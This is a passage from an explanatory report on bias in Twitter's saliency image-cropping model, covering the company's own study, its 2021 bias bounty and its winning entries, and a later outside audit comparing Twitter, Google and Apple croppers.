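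Contrast could also help explain the gender gap. Pictures of women's heads vary more in brightness and color, perhaps partly because of make-up. Women's pictures had higher maximum saliency scores than men's, but not higher median scores. Argmax uses only the maximum, so a small bright or dark detail can determine the crop. In the follow-up posts about Obama, a higher-contrast smile was enough to reverse the result, which is consistent with this explanation, though the posts concern only one pair of men.

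The researchers call these explanations suggestive rather than conclusive, and say they would not excuse the disparity. Some of the highest-scoring points were on text or logos instead of faces, so the backgrounds of the photos could have helped or hurt a group. The team did not check whether the human gaze data used for training was biased. Jutta Williams, the product lead of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, suspected that it was. She told Tech Brew that a saliency model multiplies "an unconscious bias" millions of times. The people whose eyes researchers track are often college students, who may not look at pictures the way everyone else does. The researchers did not test Williams' suspicion or the contrast explanation with an experiment that changed one factor at a time.

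### Argmax bias

Argmax made the differences in score matter more, whatever their cause, because even a tiny lead puts the same person in every preview of a picture. If two people's scores tie exactly, software that breaks ties by a fixed rule still picks the same person each time. Yee and colleagues argue that this effect grows worse on a social network, where a few pictures from popular accounts reach a very large share of the audience. Viewers never see the other possible crops and may come to associate an event with the person in the preview. The researchers present this as a theory that still needs user studies.

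Argmax also means that the WikiCeleb percentages show only how often each group won, not by how much. A 54 to 46 split could come from many narrow wins or many wide ones, and a method that accounted for the margins would reduce the disparity much more if the wins were narrow.

### Crops of women's bodies

Users had also complained that previews sometimes showed a woman's chest or legs and cut off her head, which is known as a male-gaze crop. To check this, the researchers randomly chose 100 pictures of women and 100 of men from those that were at least 1.25 times as tall as they were wide and had more than one salient region. Such pictures were more likely to show the whole body and to contain something other than the head that the crop could focus on.

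The model cropped away from the head in at most 3 of 100 pictures for either gender, and in those it cropped to something like a badge or a jersey number. The researchers found the same pattern in ten pictures per gender that showed more exposed skin, and when they used another publicly available saliency model.

Twitter's researchers concluded that the model might not have learned a male gaze, and called the analysis preliminary. Three cases in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate of more than 8%, and even a 1% rate would affect a great many pictures on Twitter. The result also depends on the kind of picture, since Prabhu and colleagues later found frequent male-gaze crops in full-body photos taken in front of logo-covered backdrops.

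Such a crop can do harm even when its cause is innocent. Someone who sees a preview of a woman's torso can't know that the software centered the crop on a jersey number, and will see the image in the context of a long history of pictures that present women as sexual objects.

### The case against a fairer crop

Yee and colleagues argued that adjusting a model until a 54 to 46 split became 50 to 50 would not be enough. Demographic parity measures only how often people from each group appear, not what their appearance means. If a photo contains one lighter-skinned and one darker-skinned person, a crop showing the darker-skinned person counts the same whether the two are software engineers or criminals, even though it is welcome in the first case and may reinforce a stereotype in the second.

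They also rejected the assumption behind saliency cropping that every picture has a best, or at least acceptable, crop that eye-tracking data can predict. People usually have a reason for posting a picture, and that reason may have little to do with where the average viewer looks. A crop that ignores that reason takes away the user's say in how the picture represents them, even if the software treats all groups equally. Prabhu had made a similar objection in September 2020, before anyone had measured the effect on a large scale.

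This argument would apply to almost any automatic crop, even if the WikiCeleb experiment had found perfect parity. The researchers accepted that automatic cropping might be suitable where the audience is smaller and the subjects are less sensitive. They compared six approaches.

| Approach | User's control | Risk of argmax bias | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop around the highest-scoring point (Twitter's method) | None | High | Small leads produce consistent disparities |
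| Choose the point at random, weighted by saliency | None | Reduced | The same picture gets different previews, and some focus on a dull spot |
| Crop around an average of the salient points | None | Reduced | The crop can land between two faces, and small edits can move it |
| Let the user choose among the top few points | Some | Greatly reduced | More work, and none of the points may suit |
| Let the user choose the focal point | Full | None | More work, even for people who don't care about the crop |
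| Show the whole picture, with padding if needed | Full | None | Very tall or wide pictures become too small to read |

Averaging would have worked badly for Arcieri's picture, because the midpoint between Obama and McConnell was blank. The fourth and fifth approaches let the user choose between faces. The user may also leave someone out, but that is then a person's decision about a particular picture. The researchers also mentioned combining approaches, such as cropping automatically but asking the user to confirm when the top points are far apart. They preferred showing the whole picture where possible, and recommended user studies, especially with people from marginalized groups, before a company chose any other approach.

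### The removal of the automatic crop

In March 2021, before it published the study, Twitter began testing full-image display for single-image tweets on its iOS and Android apps. The apps still cropped very tall or wide images, but around the center instead of a predicted focal point, according to Neowin's *Twitter is testing proper previews for tall images, support for higher resolutions*. In May, Twitter released the change to all users of the apps, along with an accurate preview for people composing a tweet. The company concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people".

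KRDO's *Twitter says its image-cropping algorithm was biased, so it’s ditching it* reports that in May 2021 the company still used the saliency crop on its website and for tweets with several images. Arcieri's post had contained two images, so the old software would still have cropped the same post. If he had posted just one of them in the app, the center crop would have shown mostly blank space.

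In September 2021 a Twitter spokeswoman told Tech Brew that decommissioning the algorithm was "a work in progress". Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too* (2021) reports that the website began to show whole images on November 10. Tweets embedded in other websites and previews of linked articles still had cropped images, though Engadget doesn't specify whether the saliency model chose those crops. It is also unclear when, or whether, Twitter stopped using the model for tweets with several images.

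## Outside tests of Twitter's cropping model: the 2021 bias bounty and a 2022 audit

In the summer of 2021, while it was still phasing out the saliency crop, Twitter held a bias bounty to find faults that its own researchers had missed. A bias bounty is a contest that pays outsiders for showing harmful bias in a system, modeled on the rewards that companies offer for reports of security flaws. Vinay Prabhu, who had posted the 92 test pictures in September 2020, later worked with John Whaley and Abeba Birhane to audit Twitter's model and similar ones from Google and Apple.

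### The contest and its scoring

The idea for the bounty came from Rumman Chowdhury, the director of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, who thought companies were getting "free labor" from users who found such problems. Twitter accepted entries from July 30 to August 6, 2021, through HackerOne, a platform for security bounties, and anyone with an account could take part (Twitter, 2021). Hours before the deadline the team had eight entries, and by the next morning it had four times as many, according to Tech Brew. The team then had less than 48 hours to grade them before a workshop at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, where Twitter planned to announce the winners.

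Twitter said it was sharing the saliency model and the code that produced a crop from the highest-scoring point. But Lopez (2023), in *Power and Resistance in the Twitter Bias Discourse*, points out that entrants could use the model only as a black box, submitting a picture and getting back its saliency map, its highest score and crops in several shapes. Lopez considers this more practical than the access users had in 2020, but no more meaningful. That seems too harsh, because the previews users saw in 2020 showed only which face scored higher, while the scores also showed by how much.

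Scoring the entries was harder than in a security contest. Kyra Yee, who had led the company's earlier study, told Tech Brew that a security flaw either lets someone in or doesn't, whereas people disagree about what is harmful. So the team wrote a rubric. An entry earned base points for the type of harm it demonstrated, such as stereotyping, erasure or psychological harm. Denigration, for example, earned 10 or 20 points, depending on whether it could arise from ordinary pictures posted in good faith or only from pictures doctored by a malicious user. The judges then multiplied the base points by factors such as how severe the damage was, how many people it affected and how good the method was.

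Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised the rubric for giving extra points to harms that affected more than one marginalized community. But Costanza-Chock, who is trans, objected to the multiplier for the number of people affected, because the worst harms often fall on small groups. For example, with hypothetical multipliers of 1.0 for a small group and 1.5 for a large one, a harm worth 20 base points would score 20 if it affected the small group, while a 15-point harm to the large group would score 22.5.

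Four judges chose the winners: Ariel Herbert-Voss of OpenAI, Matt Mitchell of the Ford Foundation, Patrick Hall of the law firm Bnh.ai, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security. Members of the ethics team felt strongly about some entries that had not scored well enough to win, so they added honorable mentions. The five cash prizes totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*.

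### The winning entries

Bogdan Kulynych, a PhD student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the first prize of $3,500. He used StyleGAN2-ADA, a program that generates a realistic face from a list of numbers. A small change to the numbers produces a slightly different face, perhaps a little older or with a narrower jaw. Kulynych searched for changes that raised the face's highest saliency score as much as possible while altering the numbers as little as possible. He then looked at how the faces had changed.

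He did this for 16 faces, according to Halladay's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* (2022). HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* reports that the score rose as the skin became lighter in 37% of cases. ZDNet's *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms?* describes the same 37% more broadly, as skin that became lighter, or warmer, more saturated and higher in contrast. In a quarter of cases the face became more stereotypically feminine, in 18% younger, and in another 18% slimmer.

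Those percentages correspond to six, four, three and three of the 16 faces. Even if the 16 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure would run from about 15% to 65%. Kulynych also judged the changes himself, and no one else checked them.

Kulynych's measurements also differ from what users saw because he scored each face on its own. Twitter's own study had found that the racial preference changed when the model scored portraits separately. A face that scores higher alone will therefore not always be the one the crop keeps, and Kulynych didn't measure how often it is.

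The team HALT AI won the $1,000 second prize for finding that the model sometimes cropped out people with gray hair or dark skin and people using wheelchairs, according to The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021). One possible reason for the wheelchair result is that a seated person's face is usually lower than the others in a group photo, and gaze-prediction models of this type give extra weight to the middle of the picture.

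Roya Pakzad won the $500 third prize for an experiment with bilingual memes, in which the model favored Latin script over Arabic, 9to5Mac reports. The training data may also explain this result, because it came from a small number of viewers, and someone who can't read Arabic may well look at Arabic text less than at Latin text.

The other two prizes were worth $1,000 each. Vincenzo di Cicco, a software engineer, won the prize for the most innovative entry by showing that the model preferred emoji with lighter skin tones. Emoji are simple drawings, so differences in lighting, pose or camera can't explain this result. An anonymous entry about almost invisible pixels, covered in Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*, probably won the prize for the most generalizable entry. The entry fits the part of the rubric on doctored pictures.

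### What a one-week contest can show

Kulynych put his entry together in a week and told ZDNet that the fast pace created "the possibility of a false positive". He still thought the speed was good because it encouraged people to report harms early. Academic audits of a company's system can take months or years, while the harmful software stays in use.

False positives are a bigger problem for the contest as a whole than for any one entry. If 32 entrants each tested an unbiased model for bias on five traits, using the usual 5% significance level, they would get about eight false positives between them on average. Entrants also had no reason to submit a test that found nothing, and the viral posts of 2020 had the same weakness.

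A winning entry is therefore better treated as a lead than as a measurement. Stronger evidence supports some of these leads. For example, Kulynych's finding on feminine features is consistent with Twitter's own study, in which the model favored women 58 to 42. The findings on wheelchairs and Arabic script had no such support, and it is unclear whether Twitter ever tested them on a larger scale.

The Algorithmic Justice League's *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* argues that organizations need "digestive systems" to rank, assess and respond to reports of harm. It also warns that bounty platforms tend to side with the companies that pay them, for example over whether a finding can become public. Twitter was more open than that and linked to the code of every winning entry. It also had less to fix than most companies would, because it had already decided to move away from the model.

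Kulynych's main reservation was about the word "bias". A security bug is a mistake that the company wants to correct, but he pointed out that many harmful systems, such as an algorithm that spreads clickbait to keep people engaged, work as their designers intended. A face-recognition system could treat every group equally and still threaten everyone's privacy. He feared that companies would use bounties to legitimize such systems, since looking for bias "pre-supposes that the system should exist". Twitter's researchers had made a similar argument about automatic cropping.

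### Three croppers and 3,000 pairs of faces

For their audit, Prabhu and colleagues copied the tall format of Tony Arcieri's picture of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, with white space between two faces. McConnell's portrait was slightly taller than Obama's in that picture, so the researchers made every face 887 pixels high. They took the faces from the Chicago Face Database, which Prabhu had also used in 2020 and in which people had stated their own race and gender. They chose only faces with neutral expressions and made 500 pictures for each of the six pairings of Black and white men and women.

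The researchers ran all 3,000 through Twitter's model, Google's Crop Hints (sold as part of Cloud Vision), and a saliency tool that Apple offers to developers. Apple's model, like Twitter's, was trained on records of where people look. Apple's tool returns only one preset crop, so the researchers combined its saliency scores with Twitter's cropping rule. The Apple results therefore show how Apple's model scored the faces, but not necessarily how an Apple product would have cropped them.

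| Pairing (first group's count first) | Twitter | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women and Black women | 409 to 91 | 180 to 209 | 104 to 396 |
| White women and Black men | 448 to 52 | 99 to 299 | 111 to 389 |
| White men and Black men | 294 to 206 | 128 to 265 | 137 to 363 |
| White men and Black women | 244 to 256 | 193 to 196 | 115 to 385 |
| White women and white men | 351 to 149 | 119 to 287 | 183 to 317 |
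| Black women and Black men | 269 to 231 | 120 to 294 | 339 to 161 |

Google's counts don't add up to 500 because its tool cropped to the blank middle in 17% to 22% of the pictures, leaving out both faces. The researchers suspect that a symmetry rule like Twitter's caused this.

Across the four pairings of a white and a Black person, Twitter's model chose the white face 70% of the time. Apple's chose the Black face 77% of the time, and Google's did so in 62% of the pictures where it chose a face. Google's tool also chose Obama in Arcieri's original picture. Apple's model would have put the focal point on McConnell's red tie.

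The results for Twitter mostly show bias in the same direction as the company's own results, but the gaps are much larger. The model chose white faces over Black ones 70% of the time, compared with 54% in the WikiCeleb experiment, and white women over Black women 82% of the time, compared with 57%. The exception is the pairing of white men and Black women. The paper's text says the model chose Black faces far less often in this pairing, but its counts show a near tie, with Black women slightly ahead.

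### The contrast explanation and the auditors' warning

The large preference for white faces is hard to reconcile with Prabhu's first test, which used portraits from the same database, also on a white background. In that test, Twitter's preview showed the white face in only 43% of the pictures. Prabhu's test had 92 pictures and the other had 2,000 mixed-race pairs, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 43% and 70%. Differences in the mix of men and women might explain part of it.

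It also weakens the suggestion by Twitter's researchers that the model favored high contrast. Dark skin should stand out more than light skin against a white background, and the results for Apple and Google fit that prediction, but Twitter's model did the opposite. The researchers' point about eyes could still be right, because dark eyes contrast more with light skin whatever the background. Nobody has tested this by changing only the eyes or only the background.

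Prabhu and colleagues were wary of their own numbers. They found it "trivial" to get radically different results by changing one aspect of the pictures, such as the lighting, the shape or the brightness of the background. Someone who wanted to clear a company of bias, or to accuse it, could keep adjusting the pictures until the ratios supported the desired conclusion. The researchers therefore presented their method as the main contribution and the specific ratios as secondary.

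Their warning applies to every test of this model, including the small unpublished one Twitter ran before release, but the results still have value. The audit and the WikiCeleb experiment used different faces, layouts and backgrounds, and in both the model selected white women over Black women, and over Black men, more often than the reverse. This agreement is better evidence of a real tendency than either percentage alone. Neither test used a sample of what people post, so we don't know how often the tendency affected ordinary photos on Twitter.

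Lopez traces the instability to a mismatch between human and computer vision. A fairness test compares two people who appear "in a comparable way", but whoever builds the test judges comparability by eye, while the model responds to pixel values. Lopez cites as an example an experiment in which researchers added a faint pattern to a photo of a panda. People saw no difference, but an image classifier that had been just under 60% confident in "panda" became 99% confident in "gibbon".

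Lopez also argues that correcting the model to meet demographic parity would make little sense. A saliency model has no category for people, let alone for race or gender. To equalize the results, engineers would have to add a second system that found the faces and guessed each person's race and gender, and such systems also make errors.

### Red-carpet photos

Prabhu and colleagues also looked for male-gaze crops. They had noticed that the examples users posted were mostly full-length photos from red-carpet events, taken in front of backdrops covered with logos. So they collected 336 photos of this kind from seven albums that Walt Disney Television published on Flickr. All showed women and were at least 1.25 times as tall as they were wide.

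Twitter's model produced a male-gaze crop in 138 of them, or 41%, while Twitter's researchers had found no more than 3 in 100. The results differ mainly because the two teams chose their pictures differently. Twitter's researchers drew theirs at random from WikiCeleb's tall pictures, while Prabhu and colleagues deliberately chose the setting in which the problem had appeared. The 41% is therefore a rate for red-carpet photos, not for pictures of women in general.

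The model had focused on a logo in the backdrop or a fashion accessory rather than the face, much as it had focused on other details in the company's few cases. Some crops were acceptable only because the logo it focused on happened to be near the woman's face.

The backdrop seems to have mattered a great deal. In the three albums from the ESPYs, a sports awards show, 67% of the photos had male-gaze crops, compared with 26% in the other four albums. Photos from one event share a backdrop and are not independent, so the true margin of error is wider than the ±5 percentage points the researchers report. The audit also included no photos of men. A man in front of the same logos might have had his head cropped out just as often, though the crop would not have had the same meaning.

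Google's tool included the whole face in all but three of the 336 photos, and Apple's model never produced a male-gaze crop. Both focused on faces where Twitter's model focused on logos, so the problem was not inherent in saliency cropping. The researchers cautioned against concluding that the two rivals were better overall, since they had tested only one kind of photo and one crop shape. Both rivals also showed large racial gaps in the paired-face test.

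### Critics, the end of the ethics team and later bounties

Lopez's broader argument is about power. The data behind Twitter's model recorded where a small number of people looked. One dataset had 15 viewers, another had 120, and a third used mouse movements instead of eye tracking. The model used this small group's viewing habits to crop pictures for millions of people. Users and researchers resisted by documenting bias, and Twitter gave way, although it could have disputed their findings because they depended so much on the choice of pictures.

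Lopez argues that the bounty then let Twitter turn the criticism to its advantage, because for $7,000 the company got several dozen hours or more of outside research, paid nothing to most of the people who did it, and strengthened its image as an open company. The point about pay is hard to dispute, since there were about 32 entries and five prizes. Some 27 entrants received no money, although the contest's founder had objected to free labor. The point about motives is less certain, because Lopez relied on public documents and acknowledges that they would not show any conflicts within the company. Tech Brew's interviews show that the ethics team had to win over executives and work through legal, security and budget questions before it could hold the contest.

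*Bound by the Bounty*, a 2023 paper on harms to queer people, places bias bounties among efforts to involve affected communities in evaluating AI. It notes that companies often carry out audits defensively, after criticism, and that audits rarely examine the balance of power between auditors and communities. Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was more welcoming. In Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination?*, she was glad to see Twitter recognize that an internal team is often not enough.

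Chowdhury had hoped to turn the contest into a permanent rewards program at Twitter. Elon Musk took over the company in October 2022 and shut down the ethics team, as Lopez recounts. That team had studied the crop, published the results and run the bounty.

Other organizations took up the idea, though perhaps fewer than some people expected. Halladay reported in January 2022 that "a handful" of technology companies on HackerOne were exploring bounties for AI flaws, and that the research firm Forrester predicted at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties that year. Chowdhury and Jutta Williams, who had also worked on Twitter's contest, co-founded Bias Buccaneers. The group's first bounty involved Microsoft, Twitter, Splunk and Oracle, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, and the group planned at least two more for 2023.

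Humane Intelligence later announced a series of ten bounties with support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and offered $10,000 in prizes for the first. Entrants had to build a model that predicted whether a prompt would lead a language model to produce biased or misleading output, among other things. Twitter, by contrast, had paid people to find harm in a system it had used on its own customers. It is unclear whether any large company has done this since, or what bias bounties achieved in 2025 and 2026.
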